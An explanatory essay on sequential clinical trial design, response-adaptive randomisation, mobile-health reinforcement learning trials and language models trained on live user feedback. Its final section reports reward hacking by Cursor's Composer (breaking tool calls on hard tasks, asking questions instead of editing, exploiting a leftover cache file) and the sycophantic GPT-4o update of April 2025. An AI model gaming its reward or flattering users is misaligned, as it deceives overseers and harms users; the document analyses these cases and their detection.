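Later trials compare a treatment with a control, and the investigators usually want to stop early if the answer becomes clear. By convention, they conclude that there is a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there is no real difference, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced tests as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%, and with 20 it is 25%. Five independent tests would give 23%, but the increase is smaller here because the tests share data.

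A stopping boundary raises the threshold to bring the total false-positive rate back to 5%. For five looks, Pocock's boundary requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 by the last. For two treatments that each help 70% of patients, the table gives the observed difference, in percentage points, that would stop the trial.

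| Patients per group | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| 400 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 600 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 800 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien–Fleming makes early stopping rare and leaves the final test almost unchanged, so it suits a trial that should normally run to the end. Both boundaries fail if people look at the results more often than planned. An auditor can detect extra looks by comparing the planned schedule with a record of who opened the results and when.

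A trial that stops early also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it stops when the results happen to be extreme. If the true difference is 5 points, a trial that crosses Pocock's boundary at the first look will show a difference of at least 11. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) therefore recommends estimates that correct for the stopping rule. It also recommends timing the first look so that enough patients have been followed long enough to judge safety.

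These thresholds guard against false claims of benefit, but they are too strict for detecting harm, because a trial should stop before a treatment looks 21 points worse than the control. Trials can set a lower threshold for harm and accept more false alarms, because stopping a good treatment by mistake usually does less damage than continuing a dangerous one.

### What zero events can prove

Suppose n independent patients receive a drug and none is harmed. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bound a harm at one in 10,000, a trial therefore needs about 30,000 patients, none of whom is harmed.

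One harmed patient among the 30,000 loosens the bound to about one in 6,300, and restoring it would take a total of about 47,000 cases with no further harm. If doctors notice only half of the harms, 30,000 cases with no reported harm give a bound of one in 5,000.

With very few patients, the exact formula is better than 3/n. If three patients show no toxicity, the result is still compatible with a toxicity rate of up to 63%, so escalating in a 3+3 trial is a decision to try the next dose and provides little evidence that the last one was safe. In either formula, n should count only independent cases. If 300 people each take 100 doses and the harm depends on a person's genes, n is 300 and the bound is 1%.

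### Who may see the results

Someone has to look at the interim data to apply a stopping rule, but knowing the results can distort the rest of the trial. Investigators who hear of a disappointing early result may recruit fewer patients, and participants may drop out. An independent data monitoring committee therefore reviews the results by treatment group while investigators and the company remain unaware of them. Under the E20 draft, people with access to these results should generally come from outside the company and have no conflict of interest or other role in the trial.

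Decisions can leak information too. If a trial's new target size depends on the estimated effect, anyone who knows the formula can work out the effect from the size. One remedy in the draft is to allow only a few sizes, so that many results lead to the same one.

The committee also needs some freedom to use judgement. A rule for stopping a trial that looks hopeless can be non-binding, which lets the committee continue without raising the chance of a false claim of benefit. The rules are looser still in early dose-finding, where the company's own specialists may need to help interpret the data because a model's recommended dose has to be weighed against side effects that the model leaves out.

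### Guidance in 2026

E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It covers trials that can change in planned ways as results arrive, such as by stopping early, dropping a dose or changing the odds that a participant is assigned to each treatment. The ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that a year later the ICH assembly adopted only one new final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, so E20 was still a draft. The assembly scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026, and a company planning a trial should check whether E20 has since become final. Until it does, existing regional guidance remains valid, including the US Food and Drug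 Administration's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials.

Under the draft, companies should justify each adaptation and keep the number small in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. When the chance of a false positive is estimated by simulation, the draft suggests 100,000 or more runs per scenario. If the true rate is 2.5%, 100,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 1,000 runs. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports an industry objection that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to trials without adaptations.

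Regulators have not fully agreed on Bayesian methods, as a footnote in E20 notes. In January 2026 the FDA published a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on using these methods to reach a trial's main conclusion, including methods that borrow data from earlier trials. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), companies must supply explicit criteria for success, a justified prior, an advance assessment of how often the design would lead to a wrong conclusion, and computations that reviewers can follow.

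The prior needs such scrutiny because borrowing data from an earlier trial can make an estimate worse. Suppose 14 of 20 patients respond in a new trial, and 50 of 100 responded in an earlier one. The new trial alone gives an estimated response rate of 70%, and pooling the two gives 53%. If the earlier patients were much sicker, the pooled estimate is worse despite the larger sample. E20 therefore recommends that companies also analyse the new data without borrowing.

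### What carries over to staged software release

In a staged release, an operator gives an update to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Suppose the update harms one user in 10,000. A first stage of 10,000 users has a 63% chance of including at least one case and harms one person on average. Releasing the update to a million users at once would harm about 100. Operators can apply clinical trial practice directly by using small first stages, pausing between stages, correcting stopping thresholds for repeated looks at the data, and having someone outside the product team decide whether to continue.

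The share of users who receive a release is a poor counterpart to a dose, because a higher dose raises the risk to each patient, while a wider release usually exposes more people to the same risk. Dose escalation is a closer model for widening what a system may do, such as letting it draft payments, then send small ones, then send any amount. Even then, the 20–33% toxicity target used in cancer trials would be unacceptable in an ordinary product.

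Delayed harm is a greater problem for software than for clinical trials because releases move faster. E20 cautions that adaptive designs may not suit trials that recruit patients much faster than their outcomes appear, and a software company can add a million users in an hour. Suppose half of the affected users show the harm within two weeks, and half of the remainder in the two weeks after that. A two-day stage then reveals about 9% of the cases it causes. If it has harmed ten people, there is a 37% chance that the operator sees none of those cases before moving to the next stage.

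Harm may also fall mainly on certain users. If 1% of users are vulnerable to a chatbot's bad advice, 30,000 cases without harm include only about 300 of these users, and the upper bound on their rate of harm is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. Drug trials have this problem too, but investigators examine participants before enrolling them. A software operator often doesn't know which users are vulnerable, so it can't count them separately.

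A drug stays the same compound from one stage to the next, but a system that keeps learning changes. If six successive versions each handle 5,000 cases without harm, only 5,000 of the 30,000 cases come from the latest version, which gives an upper bound of about one in 1,700 on its rate of harm. The operator can count the earlier cases only if the updates could not have affected the harm in question.

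Trial participants also consent to take part, and E20 specifies that consent forms should cover possible changes to the trial. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* simulated a CRM trial in which patients could choose one dose higher than the method recommended. When everyone did, the average toxicity rate rose from 21.5% to 34.0%, while the share of trials that found the right dose barely changed, from 44.9% to 42.6%. When only some did, the rate among the others stayed near 21.5%, so the extra risk fell on those who had chosen it. Users in the first stage of a software release usually have no such choice and may not know that they are in it. An operator can let people opt in to early versions, but volunteers may be more skilled than other users or better at spotting faults, so an absence of problems among them is weaker evidence about everyone else.

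## Response-adaptive randomisation in clinical trials

In an ordinary two-arm trial, half the patients keep receiving the treatment that looks worse until a stopping rule ends the trial. Response-adaptive randomisation changes the odds of assignment to each treatment as results arrive, usually so that more patients get the treatment that is doing better. Many learning systems choose their actions in the same way, so trial statisticians' long dispute over this method also matters to the people who run such systems.

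### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the first rule of this kind in 1933. The next patient receives treatment A with a probability equal to the current probability that A is the best treatment. With two treatments that either succeed or fail, it works as follows:

1. Before the trial, treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for both treatments.
2. Draw one success rate at random from the current belief about each treatment, and give the next patient the treatment with the higher draw.
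3. Update the belief about that treatment by Bayes' rule when the result arrives, then return to step 2.

Suppose the first patient receives A and recovers. Bayes' rule gives the belief about A's success rate x a density of 2x. The belief about B is still uniform, so the chance that B's rate is below x is simply x. The probability that A is better is therefore

∫₀¹ 2x · x dx = 2/3,

and the second patient has a two-in-three chance of receiving A. If that patient does receive A, the probability rises to 3/4 after a recovery and returns to 1/2 after a failure. If the patient receives B and does not recover, it rises to 5/6.

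Odds of five to one after two patients are extreme, so statisticians often moderate the rule. Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen raise each treatment's probability to a power, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. A power of 1 gives Thompson sampling, a power of 0 gives equal odds, and a power of 1/2 lowers a probability of 5/6 (83%) to 69%. Other designs begin with a period of equal odds, called a burn-in, or set upper and lower limits on the probabilities.

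Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run and is very popular in machine learning. It is still rare in clinical trials, partly because of a trial that used a different rule.

### The ECMO trials

In 1985, doctors at the University of Michigan published a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns whose lungs were failing. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The doctors assigned treatments using the randomised play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. For each infant, someone draws a ball, gives the treatment it stands for and puts it back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies.

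Only one of the 12 infants received conventional treatment, and that infant died. The other 11 received ECMO and survived.

The rule easily produces such lopsided groups. Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each treatment, one infant survives on ECMO and one dies on conventional treatment. The urn then holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. If everyone on ECMO survives, the chance that the next ten infants all receive it is

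3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 3/13, or 23%.

ECMO's supporters could point to survivors from the 1970s as well as to the trial. Critics replied that the comparison depended on the single infant given conventional treatment, who might have been sicker than the rest. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 infants was going to die, there was a one-in-12 chance that it would be that infant. At 95% confidence, one death in one infant is compatible with a death rate as low as 5% on conventional treatment, and 11 survivals in 11 infants are compatible with a death rate as high as 24% on ECMO. The trial alone therefore could not rule out that ECMO was worse.

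A second trial, in Boston, assigned infants to two treatments with equal odds until four had died on one of them, then gave all later infants the other. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that 28 of 29 infants survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. According to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, both trials caused controversy over how the doctors had assigned treatments and obtained consent.

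British doctors then ran a much larger trial that randomly assigned newborns, with equal odds, to conventional care or to referral to one of five ECMO centres. In results published in 1996, 30 of the 93 infants referred for ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. A later review pooled four trials and found that 77% of infants survived with ECMO and 44% without it.

The Michigan urn favoured the better treatment but left other doctors with too little evidence to act on. In the Boston and British trials, another 102 infants received conventional treatment, and 58 of them died. A more balanced first trial would have given a few more infants conventional treatment but might have settled the question sooner. Robertson and colleagues report that the controversy discouraged the use of response-adaptive randomisation for about 20 years. One exception was a trial of the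 antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the same urn but only after a burn-in.

### Platform trials with many treatments

Modern trials with adaptive odds usually compare several treatments. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, sets the odds separately for patients whose tumours have different measurable features, called biomarkers. It drops treatments that do badly, adds new ones, and moves promising ones to further testing. REMAP-CAP began with severe pneumonia and later tested treatments for COVID-19. Both trials use adaptive odds as one part of a larger design, so their success doesn't show how well adaptive odds work on their own.

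Adaptive odds have a clearer advantage when there are many treatments, because the trial can assign fewer patients to the poor ones without shrinking the control group. Suppose 600 patients are divided between a control and four new treatments. Equal odds put 120 in each group. Adaptive odds might instead put 200 on the control, 220 on the best new treatment and 60 on each of the others. If outcomes vary equally in every group, the adaptive split lowers the standard error of the comparison of the best treatment with the control by 24%.

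*Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide, recommends much the same approach, with a fixed and relatively large share for a common control and adaptive odds among the other treatments. For trials with two arms, it favours fixed odds or tightly restricted adaptive ones. But adaptive odds can also do worse in trials with more arms, and Robertson and colleagues cite simulations with five treatments in which several common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal odds to select the better treatments.

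### Sending patients to the worse treatment

Thall advises anyone whose colleague proposes response-adaptive randomisation to "Just Say No". One reason is that early bad luck can shift the odds of assignment against the better treatment. In simulations of trials with up to 200 patients, Thall and colleagues found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of putting at least 20 more patients on the worse treatment than on the better one.

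Robertson and colleagues reran the comparison without early stopping and with more kinds of rule. With success rates of 25% and 35% and 200 patients, Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of trials. This happened in 7% of trials when a fair coin was tossed for each patient, and in 1% or less under several other adaptive rules, including the play-the-winner urn. The imbalance became much rarer under Thompson sampling when the trial had 654 patients, enough for equal randomisation to detect the difference 80% of the time. With 200 patients and a better treatment that succeeded in more than about 40% of cases, every adaptive rule they tested did better than the coin.

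They also point out that imbalances towards the worse treatment are most common when the treatments are nearly equal, which is when they do the least harm. With rates of 25% and 35%, a split of 110 to 90 in favour of the worse treatment causes one more failure on average than an even split. Thompson sampling produced nearly as many successes as giving everyone the better treatment. These results count against the claim that adapting the odds usually defeats its own purpose. An individual trial is still at risk, though, because Thompson sampling could get stuck on the worse treatment even with 654 patients. Assigning patients in balanced blocks removes this risk.

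### Power and patient benefit

Critics also argue that adaptive odds reduce power, the chance of detecting a real difference. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, splitting 200 patients 160 to 40 instead of evenly raises the variance of the estimated difference by 56%, so a trial with that split needs 56% more patients for the same precision.

With success-or-failure outcomes, however, the variance usually differs between treatments, because it is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is highest when p is 50%. The split with the most statistical power assigns patients in proportion to the square roots of these variances. With success rates of 20% and 35%, that puts 54% of patients on the better treatment. With rates of 70% and 90%, it puts 60% on the worse one, so the best design for learning is worse for the patients in the trial than an equal split. A compromise is to use the square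 roots of the success rates themselves, which always puts more patients on the better treatment.

*A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) publishes a reply to a 2011 paper by Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, who found little benefit from adaptive odds but had tested only Thall and Wathen's rule. The reply adds a rule by Feifang Hu and Li-Xin Zhang that aims at a chosen split, and compares the designs at sample sizes that each give about 80% power.

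| Success rates | Design | Patients needed | Share on worse treatment | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 35% | Equal odds | 219 | 50% | 159 |
| | Fixed 2:1 | 240 | 33% | 168 |
| | Thall and Wathen | 218 | 32% | 152 |
| | Hu and Zhang | 210 | 43% | 150 |
| 40% and 65% | Equal odds | 97 | 50% | 46.1 |
| | Fixed 2:1 | 111 | 33% | 48.1 |
| | Thall and Wathen | 102 | 31% | 43.7 |
| | Hu and Zhang | 93 | 44% | 42.6 |

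Hu and Zhang's rule does not lose power, but its benefit is smaller than the table suggests. In the first case it has nine fewer failures than equal odds partly because it has nine fewer patients. If those nine people later receive the better treatment, it will still fail for about six of them, so the rule prevents about three failures among 219 people. Thall and Wathen's rule prevents about six by the same calculation, but its split varies twice as much from trial to trial. Sofia Villar, who edited the note, adds that rules of this type can considerably raise the rate of false positives under standard tests. A corrected test might need more patients than the table shows.

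Villar also lists assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's conclusion: doctors could observe outcomes quickly, the trials could not stop early, and the control was never better than the new treatment. Changing any of these could change the conclusion. For example, adaptive odds are less useful when outcomes are slow to appear.

### When patients change over time

If the patients joining a trial change over time, two equally effective treatments can appear to differ. Suppose treatments A and B both succeed in 50% of the first 100 patients and 70% of the next 100, who are healthier. The trial assigns the first group with equal odds. A looks better by luck, so the trial gives A to 80 of the second group and B to 20. On average, A then has 81 successes in 130 patients (62%) and B has 39 in 70 (56%), only because more of A's patients came from the healthier group.

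Michael Proschan and Scott Evans, who discourage adaptive odds in general, think such trends are likely in long platform trials and in epidemics. Robertson and colleagues report simulated trials of 100 patients in which both treatments were equally good and the success rate rose steadily by up to 24 percentage points. The target false-positive rate was 5%. Under Thall and Wathen's rule, the actual rate was about 9% without a trend and almost 15% with the largest trend. Under a rule that strongly favours patients' immediate benefit, it rose from 5% to almost 25%. It stayed just above 5% under a rule that targets the compromise split.

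Comparing patients only within the same period removes the false difference in the example. Statisticians can also use a re-randomisation test, which keeps the patients' results fixed, reruns the assignment rule thousands of times and counts how often chance alone gives as large a difference. Both methods can reduce statistical power. Even without a trend over time, adapting the assignment odds tends to make the estimated success rate of each treatment too low, because of the hot stove effect.

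Robertson and colleagues are right that these objections do not apply to every adaptive rule. But the rules that avoid most of them stay fairly close to equal odds and bring modest benefits. The rules that help patients most are also the most vulnerable to imbalance and trends. For a two-arm trial that must convince other doctors, restricting the odds is safer.

### HeartSteps

Health apps can randomise the same person hundreds of times, so they can learn from far more decisions than they have participants. HeartSteps encourages people to walk by sending suggestions to their phones. Its first version did not adapt. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version sent some kind of activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 60% at each decision. The trial randomised 37 inactive but healthy adults five times a day for 42 days. It showed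 that suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) used these data to design a second version for people with mildly raised blood pressure. It uses a form of Thompson sampling and updates its estimates every night. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. To allow for annoyance, the algorithm keeps a "dosage" score, which it multiplies by 0.95 at each decision and raises by 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the previous decision. It estimates how much another suggestion would reduce future activity at that dosage, and compares this with the immediate benefit.

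The limits on the algorithm's probabilities apply only when both actions are acceptable. If the phone's sensors indicate that someone may be driving, the app sends nothing. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a trial in which 91 users received suggestions at fixed probabilities for a week before the algorithm began to adapt. It also introduces a resampling test for whether an algorithm's apparent personalisation could be due to chance.

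### Oralytics

Oralytics prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 participants, each of whom took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and it updated its model every Sunday. Each person's 140 decisions provided only a small amount of noisy data, so the algorithm used one model for all participants. In later simulations, this gave an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing per decision, only slightly more than the 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person.

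To check whether the algorithm had learned, the researchers ran the trial 500 times in simulations where prompts had no effect in a given situation. They compared these results with the algorithm's estimates from the real trial for each of 16 situations. It had learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning when someone has brushed almost ideally, received more prompts and used the app. A similar pattern for poor brushers in the morning looked convincing on a chart, but it also appeared by chance in the simulations.

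The algorithm learned whether to send a prompt but not when. Prompt times came from participants' reports of when they usually brushed. Because these times stayed fixed throughout, randomising whether to send a prompt did not provide persistence of excitation for timing. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) reuses the trial's records of actual brushing to study timing.

### Monitoring and fallback

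Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how staff monitored Oralytics and MiWaves, an app with 122 participants that aims to reduce cannabis use and updates daily. They sort problems into three levels:

- **Red** problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, such as far too many prompts. Staff must fix them immediately.
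- **Yellow** problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing actions properly, such as missing sensor data.
- **Green** problems need documentation so that later analysts can allow for them.

Every morning, Oralytics prepared a backup schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's trial. The algorithm's server crashed twice, affecting 23 and then 24 participants, and their phones used the last schedule they had received. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. It stored faulty data but left them out of updates. Unlike a fallback that always takes the baseline action, a random schedule still produces useful evidence, but it is suitable only because sending a prompt and not sending one are both low-risk.

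Monitoring in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials detected no excessive prompting and no probabilities outside the limits. Most of the faults that did occur were ordinary software faults. In Oralytics, the central server did not wait long enough for the schedules and sent blank ones to some phones, although the algorithm was working correctly. An engineering fault also made the data of seven Oralytics participants unusable. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm, which then gave one person the prompt decision meant for another. Monitoring only the algorithm's choices would have missed most of these problems.

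### What a floor on exploration buys

HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves keep their randomisation probabilities away from 0 and 1. MiWaves uses limits of 20% and 80%, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), and *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used 10% and 90% in simulations for Oralytics. The lower limit guarantees overlap, meaning that the old policy sometimes took the actions a new one would take.

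To estimate later how a policy of always sending a prompt would have performed, researchers usually weight each result after a prompt by the inverse of the probability of sending it. If that probability was 20%, each result counts as five decisions. If it was 1%, each counts as 100, so a few unusual evenings could determine the estimate. If it was 0%, there are no results to weight.

The table assumes that the algorithm has already identified the better action, that this action adds ten seconds of brushing, and that results vary equally under both actions.

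| Lower limit | Uses of the worse action in 1,000 decisions | Standard error of the difference, relative to equal odds | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal odds) | 500 | 1.0 | 5 seconds |
| 20% | 200 | 1.25 | 2 seconds |
| 10% | 100 | 1.7 | 1 second |
| 1% | 10 | 5.0 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0% | 0 | No estimate possible | 0 seconds |

Moving from equal odds to a 20% floor removes more than half of the loss and raises the standard error by only 25%. Lowering the floor from 10% to 1% saves another 0.9 seconds of brushing per decision but triples the standard error. With a 20% floor, each participant loses up to 280 seconds of brushing over 140 decisions. Gazi and colleagues accept that HeartSteps' limits probably reduced its short-term reward in exchange for better data for the next version. A floor may also benefit participants, because it lets the algorithm detect when a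 once-useful prompt has stopped working.

Limiting the probability of sending a message doesn't make it repeatable across trials. If sending and not sending are equally good, the estimated probability that one is better keeps changing as data accumulate, so Thompson sampling might favour sending in one trial and not sending in an identical one. MiWaves and Oralytics therefore use a smooth curve, which keeps the probability of sending moderate when the estimated benefit is near zero and approaches the limits only when the benefit is clearly positive or negative.

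A floor on assignment probabilities that shortens toothbrushing by two seconds in one trial may be unacceptable in another where the outcome is death. At the death rates in the British ECMO trial, keeping 20% of infants on conventional care would cause about five more deaths per 100 infants than giving ECMO to all of them. Once there is strong enough evidence that one treatment is worse, such a trial should stop assigning it, even though later researchers would learn more if it continued.

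## Language models trained on live use

HeartSteps and Oralytics choose whether to send a message, while a language model chooses among countless possible texts. The model explores whenever it writes, because the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. If users respond better to some answers, training can make those answers more likely.

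This kind of exploration is undirected, and it covers only what the model already has some chance of writing. A large product's volume makes up for much of that. Cursor's code-suggestion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, so a type of suggestion that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each request appears about 400 times a day. A personal assistant that learns from ten conversations will almost certainly never produce one that rare.

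### Turning clicks into rewards

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

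0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of those that earned a low one. Suppose the model shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability s. The average reward is then s(p − 0.25), and the average update to the internal score that determines s is proportional to

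s(1 − s)(p − 0.25).

At s = 50%, the factor s(1 − s) is 0.25. At s = 1% it is about 0.01, so the model relearns about 25 times more slowly if programmers start to want a suggestion that it has almost stopped showing. If s reaches zero, it doesn't relearn at all.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, nearly all of the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. How many of the suggestions Tab now withholds would have been accepted can't be determined from the log.

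Acceptance can also be the wrong thing to maximise. Ten suggestions of five characters with a 60% acceptance rate save 30 characters of typing, while ten of 80 characters with a 30% rate save 240. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to optimise for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

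The reward is also noisy, because a live user normally gives one verdict on one answer. If users accept one style of suggestion 31% of the time and another 30%, an operator needs about 33,000 suggestions of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An automatic judge can provide more feedback than users do, but its scores may not measure what users value. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced Tab's method without a large group of users by having another language model score each completion from 0 to 10. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. Some of that gain may come from learning what this particular judge scores highly.

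### A new Composer every few hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trained it on live use:

1. Serve the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and record how users respond to it.
2. Convert billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights.
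4. Run the new checkpoint on a set of fixed tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, and deploy it if there are no significant regressions.

The whole cycle took about five hours, which kept the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Cursor expected older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helped. Updates could be this fast because users usually responded to an edit within an hour.

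Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users waited, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are similar to the user responses that Cursor used as rewards, so they show that training improved its targets, but they are weaker evidence that the code was better, since a user may keep an edit that contains a hidden bug.

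### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a set format. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, presumably as useless data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward for discarded examples.

A discarded example has no direct effect on the weights, so the behaviour probably spread indirectly. When valid attempts at hard tasks keep earning negative rewards, training makes those attempts less likely. The probabilities of all outputs must sum to 1, so other outputs become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalised.

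Suppose Composer receives 60 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. If it attempts them all, it succeeds on 54 + 8 = 62 of 100 recorded tasks. If it breaks the tool call on every hard task, the log keeps only the easy ones, with 54 successes in 60. The recorded success rate rises from 62% to 90%, but users get eight fewer successes. An operator can detect this by tracking the share of examples the pipeline discards and counting successes per request received.

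Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a model's own behaviour can trigger any filter on its training data, the operator has to decide what reward to give the filtered examples.

### Questions in place of edits

In the other failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The failure was harder to recognise because Cursor does want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but nothing in the reward made asking less attractive as it became more common. Staff noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was declining and changed the reward. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate would have fallen steeply without the change.

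Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects and 0 for a question. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model does better by asking. But a rejected edit may be only a small nuisance to the user. If the user gains 1 from a kept edit, loses 0.25 from a rejected one and loses 0.1 from an unnecessary question, the same edit has an expected value to the user of 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, compared with −0.1 for the question. The user is better off with the edit whenever its chance of being kept is above 12%, but the model edits only when that chance is above 50%.

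This resembles the turn-off phenomenon, in that the system acts less and less, collects less data about acting, and nothing internal makes it start again. But a cautious controller holds back because the effect of its action is uncertain, and it acts normally once that uncertainty is resolved. In the example above, Composer would ask the question even if its estimate of the 40% were exact. Extra exploration would therefore fix the cautious controller, but in Composer it would only confirm that asking earns more reward.

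An operator can distinguish too little exploration from a wrong reward by making the system edit on a small random share of the low-risk requests where it would have asked. If these edits earn more reward than questions, the system has underestimated them and needs to explore more. If they earn less, as in the example, but users welcome them, the reward is wrong. In the example, giving unnecessary questions a reward of −0.76 would lower the model's threshold to the user's 12%. Once editing has become rare, the operator may need to both correct the reward and increase exploration, because the model relearns slowly from actions it seldom takes.

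Composer also found loopholes in simulated training. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, it recovered the form of a deleted function from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor's monitoring tools detected this too.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training is more exposed to such loopholes but also makes them harder to exploit without being caught. A simulator records a higher score, whereas real users who need working code complain, and each complaint serves as a bug report. This is a good argument for failures that users can see and dislike, but it does not cover failures that they enjoy.

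### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that these changes, though each had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effects.

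Changes that pass individual tests can fail together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. To detect the reversal, developers would have to test the combined update and measure flattery.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

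The A/B test could not independently check the new reward because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them, and the flattery then improves its test results. A larger test would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The testers' doubts were the only evidence of a problem before the launch.

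By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. In it, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

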